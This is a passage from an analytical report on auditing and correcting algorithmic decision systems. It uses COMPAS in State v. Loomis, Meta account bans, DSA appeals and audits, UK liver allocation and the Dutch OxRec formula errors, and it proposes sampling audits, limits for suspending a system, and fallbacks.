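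The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a similar challenge to an assessment system in Nebraska. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are using AI to help check who qualifies for benefits as those checks become more frequent. De Liban told Axios that Arkansas had never projected how large its cuts would be. A state could estimate its cuts before launch by running the new rule on last year's assessments and having nurses visit the people who would lose the most.

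### The secret formula in State v. Loomis

Arkansas eventually had to explain its algorithm in court, but Eric Loomis never saw the formula for his COMPAS risk score. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The sentencing report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the judge cited them among his reasons for ruling out probation.

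Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe kept as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used confidential information that the defendant could not "deny or explain".

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court called this comparison "imperfect". Loomis had the same report as the judge, which listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

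This part of the ruling is weak because a score can be wrong even when every answer used to calculate it is right. That happened to the people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. It also happened in federal prisons, where consultants found the faulty weights in PATTERN only because they could examine the data and code.

The court nevertheless allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. They may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. A judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

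- the supplier has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

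The court expected officials to update these warnings as research appeared. The warnings are better than nothing, but they are addressed to the judge and give the defendant no new way to challenge a score. They are also vague, so a judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell how far to discount an 8 out of 10. A more useful warning would give the share of people in Wisconsin with that score who were later rearrested.

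Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A judge defending a sentence has an obvious reason to say this, though it may be true. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but insisted that judges may "consider" a score and may not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to enforce when only the judge knows how much the score affected the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

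### Trade secrecy against the right to challenge evidence

A supplier has a legitimate interest in keeping its formula secret, since a rival could copy a published one without paying for the research. Defendants might also tailor their interview answers if they knew which ones raised the score. But Northpointe's guide, which the court cited, explains that the scores depend largely on criminal history, which a defendant's answers cannot change.

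Keeping COMPAS's formula secret may not benefit the public much either, since Dressel and Farid's formula was about as accurate with only two inputs. If a court can use an equally accurate published score, such as a fixed-point score like the PSA, it gains little from a secret one and makes its sentences harder to defend.

If a court has already bought a scoring tool with a secret formula, it can let an expert for the defence examine the formula under a confidentiality order, as judges often do in disputes between companies. The order would keep the formula from the supplier's rivals. It would not help defendants who cannot afford an expert, so the court or the public defender's office should pay for one examination and share the findings with every defence lawyer.

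Even with the formula, a defendant would also need to know whom the developers studied and how accurate the score has been for people like him. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

### The Oversight Board's decision on account bans

Platforms publish most of their rules, but users who lose an account may still be unable to tell which rule led to the ban. On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and other posts abused her, used an anti-gay slur against politicians and showed a couple in an apparent sex act.

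The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe and credible, but it was troubled by how Meta had reached the decision. Nobody reviewed the threats promptly, and the journalist got the account removed only by complaining to Meta employees she knew. Earlier action would also have given the account's owner more chances to change his behaviour.

Meta's rules were hard to understand. It can ban an account for one "egregious" violation or for an accumulation of strikes, but the Board found the line between "egregious" and merely "severe" violations unclear. One Meta page stated that users might lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another put the threshold at ten. Meta did not publish the restrictions that apply to Instagram accounts before a ban. It told the Board that the only one was a temporary loss of live broadcasting. This account had received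 that penalty ten times, but accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer do not have the feature.

More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many wrote that they did not know why Meta had banned them, or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. Several said they had been banned for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. These accounts are good evidence of how users experience a failed appeal, but they cannot show how often Meta makes mistakes, because people who believe they were wronged are much more likely to comment.

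The Board considered an appeal ineffective if a company runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It wanted users to be able to submit written reasons, keep access to the explanation after losing their account, and learn what part automation played. It also wanted platforms to prioritise human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. A better model could also improve appeals, provided it uses new information, such as the user's explanation that a post was satire.

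Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued these points as principles, not formal recommendations. Meta chose the case, and the Board heard from the journalist but not from the account's owner. Ordinary users still cannot appeal a ban to the Board. Board member Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons but many without explanation.

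### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

Users in the EU have stronger rights. Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post or account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must specify the restriction and how long it lasts, the facts and the law or rule it is based on, any use of automation to find the content or make the decision, and the ways to challenge the decision.

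Article 17 covers restrictions on content that a platform considers illegal or against its rules. It does not require a platform to explain why an acceptable post reached few people. Data protection law may sometimes help, since it lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, accept that a recommender system's choice of content could count as such a decision if the consequences are serious.

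Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. "Supervise" could allow one employee to approve thousands of automated answers, so an assurer should test these staff with planted errors, as it would any other reviewers.

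Proper human review of complaints is affordable. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard totals the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and finds 45.3 million decided complaints. The platforms reversed their original decisions at least in part in 17.7 million of these, or 39%. Spending two minutes on each complaint would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 1,700 full-time staff across all those companies.

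If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to a certified dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven of these bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. One of the largest publishes regular figures, and figures are also available for the system as a whole.

| Source and period | Cases | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% of closed cases |
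| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Disputes in which it could review the content | 59% (52% for removals, 63% for posts left up) |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | 43,000 disputes received; the rate covers those in which it could review the content | About three-quarters |

The latest row comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published on 17 November. The rise from 59% does not prove that platforms' decisions got worse, because users may have brought more clear-cut cases, such as obvious scams. A larger share of complaints about posts left up could not explain the whole rise, because platforms lost only 63% of those in the earlier period.

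The rates also leave out disputes in which the body never saw the content. In an article for Tech Policy Press, the Appeals Centre writes that when a user disputes a suspended account, it asks the platform for the last post the platform acted against, but does not receive it in the "vast majority" of cases. A user may therefore have a right to an independent review, but the reviewer has no content to assess. Even when the reviewer finds for the user, the platform does not have to comply.

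How these bodies are funded is another reason for caution. All of them are free to users, and the platform pays them whichever side wins. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards them for the number of cases they handle rather than the quality of their decisions. Charging users would be a poor remedy, because free access matters to someone who has lost a small business's account. Regulators could instead have a second body re-decide a random sample of each body's cases and publish how often the two agree.

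### What an overturn rate proves

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for care. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and reviewers reverse 80. The 80% reversal rate covers only the appealed denials, because nobody has checked the other 900. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 1,000), if those 900 were all right, to 98% (980 of 1,000), if they were all wrong.

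In general, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of wrong decisions lies between

*ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

Patients are probably more likely to appeal when a denial is clearly wrong, which would mean that well under 80% of all denials are wrong. But some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. The overturn rate doesn't show which effect is larger.

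The alleged "90% error rate" of nH Predict covers only appealed denials, and according to the lawsuit, about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

The official figures for Medicare Advantage have the same problem. KFF, a health research organisation, analysed the data that insurers report to the government and found that the insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. By the formula, between 9.6% and 97.9% of the denials were wrong.

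Even the lower figure is accurate only if every successful appeal corrected a mistake. Sometimes an appeal succeeds because the doctor has sent a document that was missing from the first request, so the denial was reasonable when the insurer made it. The patient still waited for care, but the incomplete request may have caused the delay.

A low overturn rate is not reassuring either. De Liban said that at one point before the federal ruling, 196 people in Arkansas had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. An official could have presented a 95% success rate as proof that the algorithm worked, while the software was miscalculating hundreds of people's hours. The formula assumes that reviewers decide appeals correctly, but a hearing officer who does not understand an algorithm will tend to accept its result.

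Overturn rates are still useful for finding faults. If reviewers reverse most denials for one treatment, or most bans under one rule, the organisation should look there first. They also affect incentives. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* argues that an insurer acts in bad faith if it sets a model to deny too much, knowing that most patients will not appeal. Such an insurer could profit from the patients who do not appeal even if its appeals process were excellent.

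### Reviewing decisions that nobody contested

An organisation should therefore regularly draw a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed and have independent experts decide them again without seeing the original result. If the insurer samples 200 of its 900 uncontested denials and the experts find that 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% range of about 6% to 14%, or 54 to 126 of the 900. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives a total of 134 to 206 wrongful denials. This narrows the possible share of wrongful denials among all 1,000 from 8–98% to about 13–21%.

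The inspector general of the US health department has shown that auditing a random sample of denials is practical. For a 2022 report, the office examined a random sample of 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The data are too old to reflect the tools insurers use now, but they give a far better estimate of the error rate than any number of appeals could.

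The reviewers should recalculate the score from the original answers and contact some of the people affected, because the file may omit a decisive fact. Platforms can sample bans in the same way, with extra cases from the rules that allow a ban after one violation. For court scores, a public defender's office could ask the sampled defendants to help check their records, including those who did not contest their scores.

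When the organisation finds a wrong decision in the sample, it should correct it without waiting for the person to complain, then search for everyone else affected by the same fault. Arkansas officials discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cerebral palsy error. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had not found.

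## Auditing from outside, monitoring in use and deciding when to stop

The people who build or buy a system often miss its faults, as Arkansas officials did until a 90-year-old woman sued them. An outside auditor can check for these faults periodically, and monitoring can reveal those that appear between audits. Someone must have the authority to switch the system off.

### What an outside assurer needs

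An outside assurer needs access to the system and its staff, data on decisions and their results, independence from anyone who gains from a good report, and a standard to judge by. The assurer needs the data to count the organisation's errors, which its policies don't show, and the standard to judge whether an error rate of 8%, for example, is too high.

The standard has to fit the setting. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) says that most assessments examine a system's general properties and ignore where people will use it. It recommends borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the home-care model, this might specify the applicants' ages, the questionnaire and the training of the nurses who fill it in. Staff can then tell when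 they are using the model outside those conditions.

| | Medical allocation | Content moderation | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can examine the system | National auditors, health inspectors, university researchers | Commercial auditors, regulators, approved researchers | The judiciary's own staff, researchers working with its consent |
| Records they need | Test results, offers, refusals and deaths | Removed posts and posts left up | The answers behind each score, judges' decisions and later arrests |
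| Main obstacle | Confidential records and few cases | The platform chooses and pays its auditor | Judicial independence |

Judicial independence is a good reason to limit government inspection. If a ministry could criticise judges for ignoring a risk score, it could put pressure on them in cases where the government is a party. The EU AI Act therefore forbids its enforcement authorities from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An inspectorate can still examine the probation service or prison that calculates a score. The judiciary can invite researchers to study the judge's part in the decision, as Dane County did, or hire an outside assurer and publish the findings.

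### The yearly audit of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets the DSA's main duties, such as explaining content removals and reducing systemic risks, and whether it keeps its commitments under voluntary codes of conduct. Five of the seven platforms that signed the code on hate speech included it in their 2025 audits, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Audits for 2025–26 also cover a code on disinformation.

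The platform must give its auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If it cannot reach an opinion, it explains why. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

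KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second year of audits. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in how these audits are regarded. It found that 79% of opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall, because each had dozens of duties to meet and most failed at least one.

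The overall opinions are a poor basis for comparing platforms. X received no negative opinion on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative opinion overall because the European Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive result, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions. Wikipedia's share is partly due to how the opinions were counted, because its auditor judged whole articles of the law at once and KPMG applied each judgement to every duty in the article.

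The auditors' main complaint about automated moderation was that some platforms had published no accuracy or error rates for their automated tools, or had not broken them down by language as Article 42 requires. Ten of 21 services received a negative opinion or a comment on that part of Article 42, which also covers the number of human moderators. Noticing that an error rate is missing is useful, but to check a published rate, an auditor would have to sample posts and have them labelled independently.

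### Criticism of the auditors

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Auditors still gave many negative opinions, but they were harshest about matters that are easy to check. On the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported, 43% of opinions were negative. On the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, between 5% and 9% were negative, and auditors reached no conclusion for more than one service in six.

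Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 audit reports from the first year. He found that on systemic risks the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process. For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new feature's risks before launch, but did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed. The reports were also vague about methods and evidence. KPMG likewise found that some auditors did not consistently explain in their reports how they had tested each duty.

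The auditors have a reasonable defence, because the law sets no benchmark for how well a platform must control a risk to elections or free expression. An auditor who invented one could be wrong and might face a legal challenge.

Auditors' silence during investigations is harder to defend. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised that auditors should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. As Albert points out, this removes the auditor's opinion where outside scrutiny matters most. An auditor could instead report what it found and state that the Commission may know more.

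X's audits show how a platform can avoid criticism. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and gave X negative opinions on systemic risk. Among other faults, FTI found that X had a policy of showing borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them, and had treated it purely as a safeguard without considering that it might also create risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

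Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence, but a platform that can drop a critical auditor after one report can strongly influence the next auditor. The Commission could prevent this by assigning auditors for fixed terms and paying them from a fund that all the platforms pay into. It could also specify the samples that every auditor must test.

Platforms recently published a third round of risk reports under the Digital Services Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe such documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of them, with an AI assistant that answers questions and gives page references to the originals. The library makes it easier to check whether a platform has carried out last year's recommendations.

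### Third-party assurance of a housing tool

The DSA audits cover a company's compliance with many duties. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a way to examine a single AI system. The assurer first identifies the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the people it affects. The assurer interviews them and collects the data, code, models and documents. A scoring guide then rates each stage of the system's life from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what resulted. The whole system receives one of four grades:

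1. The assurer did not have enough access to judge it.
2. The assurer had enough access, and the system falls short of basic expectations.
3. It meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. It follows best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it makes a refusal to share data part of the published result.

The researchers tried the method on a tool that a public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people: a leader, three who had designed, built and deployed the tool, and three staff who would use it. One of these staff wanted concrete information about how the model affected people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and knowledge had disappeared as people left. Interviews of an hour or two were enough to find these problems.

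However, the researchers did not interview anyone who needed housing. One staff member doubted that such people would understand the questions, but that is a reason to rewrite the questions. The researchers also did not collect the tool's data or performance results, so the trial cannot show whether the tool ranked the right people first. An assurer with only these interviews would have to give the lowest grade.

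Getting organisations to take part may be the biggest difficulty. One of six experts the researchers consulted could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. A hospital or court could make it a condition of a supplier's contract. The finding that such a service is needed deserves some caution, because accounting firms could profit from a market in AI assurance and one of them, PwC, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research.

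### What the ISO standards cover

Suppliers may offer an ISO certificate instead. Three recent international standards have similar numbers but different purposes.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements, but the certificate does not establish that any particular model is accurate or fair. When the standard was still a draft, Khlaaf warned that people often confuse managing an organisation's risks with assessing the risks of a system.

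ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people and society. It does not set requirements for certification, so a supplier that claims to be "certified to 42005" has misunderstood it. A buyer should ask to read the assessment itself.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. It makes a 42001 certificate more trustworthy but does not widen what the certificate covers.

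A certified supplier of a home-care model would therefore have a procedure for testing software, but an assurer would still need to recalculate some applicants' scores to check whether the procedure had worked.

### Monitoring the UK liver scheme

An audit or certificate describes a system at one time, but the system and the people it affects keep changing. NHS Blood and Transplant monitors its liver scheme by publishing regular reviews of who joins the waiting list, who receives offers, who gets a transplant and who dies. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Seventy-Eight Month Review* appeared in October 2024 and the ninety-month review a year later. Both use the same main measures, so readers can follow them over time.

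These reviews would probably show a large rise in deaths. Before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of adult non-urgent patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The reviews also track survival at 90 days and one year after a transplant, and neither rate has changed significantly. They compare transplants by age group, disease and hospital, so they could show that one group had begun to receive fewer livers.

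These measures would miss some harms. They record whether someone on the list is alive but not whether that person can work or sleep. They begin when a patient joins the list, so they leave out people whose doctors never referred them. One-year survival is also weak evidence about the later decades that matter most to younger patients, whom the score already tends to rank lower.

Yearly totals can also hide a short, serious fault. When NHSBT introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme also went live. It altered how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers, and NHSBT removed it on 19 September. At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from donors after brain death would have become available in those eight days.

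If the fault had led to two extra deaths, nobody could have detected them. About 100 of the roughly 1,000 adults who join the list each year die or become too ill within 12 months, and chance alone can move that total by almost 20 in either direction. A better safeguard is to run the old and new software on the same past donors before every release and compare the lists. If patients appear or disappear without explanation, the release should be postponed.

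NHSBT has also changed the scheme deliberately. On 4 October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the Transplant Benefit Score, and the new models for patients without cancer included whether the patient was in hospital. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee and a group of liver advisers, NHSBT set this factor to zero so that it no longer affected the score. The factor was statistically significant, but whether a patient is in hospital may depend partly on local practice or the number of free beds.

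This correction shows that the committee could change the score while it was in use, but by then the factor had counted for more than seven months. Death rates would have come too late to guide the change, because the October 2025 review could give two-year results only for patients who joined the list by September 2023. An organisation therefore needs some measures that respond within days, such as the share of offers going to each age group, as well as slower ones that show whether patients survived.

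### The Dutch probation service's faulty formulas

In 2018 the three Dutch probation organisations began using OxRec, a formula that uses 13 facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. Probation officers include the result in their advice to prosecutors and judges, and in 2023 and 2024 they used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate found that the probation organisations had never applied it correctly.

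The software had swapped two formulas. It used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, which made them look more dangerous, and the formula for non-prisoners on prisoners, which made them look less dangerous. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The service had no data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as if they had no such illness.

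The inspectorate estimated the effect by calculating the correct and faulty results for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers.

| Risk category from the faulty software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are percentages of possible combinations, and each combination counts once however rare it is among real defendants. The 21% error rate therefore can't be applied to the 43,500 assessments a year to estimate how many people received the wrong category. The inspectorate made a similar mistake in its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), when it referred to about a quarter of recommendations. The calculated probability was wrong in every assessment, often by only a few percentage points, but nobody has established how many people were in the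 wrong category.

The service was also using OxRec outside the conditions it was built for. Its developers had derived the weights from data on Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch officers also applied it to suspects who had not been convicted. Eleven of the 13 facts were defined differently in the Dutch version than in the Swedish data. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in the Swedish data, but the Dutch version also counted volunteering and caring for one's children.

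The swap would have been easy to find. OxRec's formulas are public, so a programmer could have calculated the results for one prisoner and one other person by hand and compared them with the software's output. The service had too few software tests and did not regularly check predictions against outcomes. No single person or body was responsible for the algorithm. Officers were also unlikely to notice the fault, since a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

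In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck also warned the service that OxRec could discriminate, because its neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the score had a minimal effect on the result, but that is a stronger reason to remove the score than to keep it. Five years later the service had neither removed the score nor tested for discrimination.

The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system because a statistical method learned its weights from data, even though those weights are now fixed. The probation service had disagreed because OxRec does not keep learning. By the inspectorate's reasoning, the MELD formula for liver patients might also count as AI, although the Commission's example of fixed scoring suggests otherwise. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore where traditional statistics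 ends and AI begins. A hand calculation would have exposed the swap regardless of the legal classification.

### Setting limits before launch

The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas in OxRec that autumn and paused it on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec more than 20,000 times between the warning and the pause. The Dutch justice ministry wrote in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that a responsible pause needed careful preparation. That is probably true, but the organisations could have prepared for a pause before they launched OxRec.

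An organisation can avoid such delays by following a procedure:

1. Before launch, choose what to measure, how often to measure it and which result will lead to suspension.
2. Name one person who can suspend the system, and a deputy. They should not need permission from the supplier or from a manager whose budget depends on the system.
3. Prepare a fallback and practise using it.
4. For every decision, keep the inputs, the result and the version of the software.
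5. After suspending the system, tell the people who rely on its results, and find and correct the decisions it affected.
6. Restart only when someone outside the team has checked the repair and the system has passed its original tests again.

In a court, the person in step two should be a senior judge or an official who answers to the judiciary, because a minister with that power could influence cases. For liver allocation, someone must be on duty at night. If a result crosses the limit and the named person decides to continue, they should publish the reason.

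Choosing a limit means trading off stopping too often against stopping too late. Suppose 2% of an insurer's denials are normally wrong, and each month outside doctors re-decide a random 100 of them. A faulty update then raises the error rate to 8%.

| Suspend if the doctors find at least | Chance of a needless suspension within a year, if the rate stays at 2% | Chance of suspension in the first month, if the rate rises to 8% |
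|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong denials | 84% | 96% |
| 6 wrong denials | 17% | 82% |
| 8 wrong denials | 1% | 55% |

The insurer could investigate at four wrong denials and suspend the system at six. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake. Some faults can be identified without statistics. If the software's score differs from a correct hand calculation, or if someone has released a change without testing it, the organisation should act at once rather than wait for a rise in deaths or arrests.

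The limit should also depend on how much harm a suspension would do. If the insurer can pay for care while doctors review the claims, a needless suspension costs it money but hurts no patient, so the limit can be strict. If the fallback is itself dangerous, stopping should require stronger evidence.

### Choosing a fallback

A court can stop using a risk score and continue to hold hearings without it, but a transplant service cannot stop allocating livers, because a donated liver remains usable for only hours.

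| System | Fallback | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Liver allocation | Return to the last tested version, or offer livers to hospitals for their most urgent patients | Where a patient is registered may matter more |
| Content moderation | Return to an earlier model, and have people review the most dangerous posts first | More harmful posts stay up, or more acceptable ones come down |
| Court risk score | The judge decides without it | Decisions may be less consistent |
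| Home care | People keep their current hours while a panel assesses new applicants | Some people wait longer |

From 27 March to 9 July 2020, because of Covid-19, NHSBT stopped offering livers to named patients and let hospitals consider each liver for any clinically urgent patient. Surgeons carried out 140 transplants for non-emergency adult patients during this time. This shows that the service can operate without ranking named patients by the score, but not that the alternative is fair. NHSBT should simulate the effects of a fallback by age, disease and hospital in advance, as it did for the main scheme, because switching would affect who waits.

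A platform can often suspend part of its system. If a model starts to remove acceptable Arabic posts under one rule, the platform can stop automatic removals in Arabic under that rule and keep the model running elsewhere. Given the errors Meta made in Brazil, a platform could also prepare a way to restore campaign accounts quickly before an election.

Withdrawing a court score also has drawbacks. While OxRec is paused, probation officers rely on a structured assessment and may have a colleague check their advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants to bring OxRec back after the repairs because it believes the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. The pause offers a chance to test this. Before deciding whether to restart, the service could compare the consistency of officers' advice with and without a corrected score.

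Some benefits also depend on a person's score. If the US government suspended PATTERN without a replacement, prisoners might be unable to use the credits that bring their release forward. Until a corrected tool was ready, Congress could allow prisons to use each person's last verified risk level, or the more favourable level if two versions of the tool disagreed.

### Correcting past decisions

The Dutch ministry argues that nobody can now establish whether OxRec's errors changed an officer's advice, let alone a judge's decision, because nobody can reconstruct the officer's judgement. This is a fair point about causation, but the service can still look for people the errors may have harmed.

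*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, so it probably still has many people's answers. It could recalculate their scores, identify the people whose category was too high and offer a new assessment to anyone still in prison or under supervision. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, and the service could start with those. Defence lawyers should receive the corrected results, since they may know whether the score mattered in court.

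People whose scores were too low need different treatment. It would be unfair to lengthen someone's sentence because the state had made a programming error. The service could consider the corrected score and how the person has behaved since at the next regular review of their supervision.

After a fault in liver allocation like the one in September 2019, NHSBT could rerun each offer list with the correct software and identify any patient who should have been on it. It could tell any of these patients still waiting what happened and consider giving them extra priority. That would disadvantage other patients on the waiting list, so NHSBT should decide how much priority to give before it knows who would benefit.
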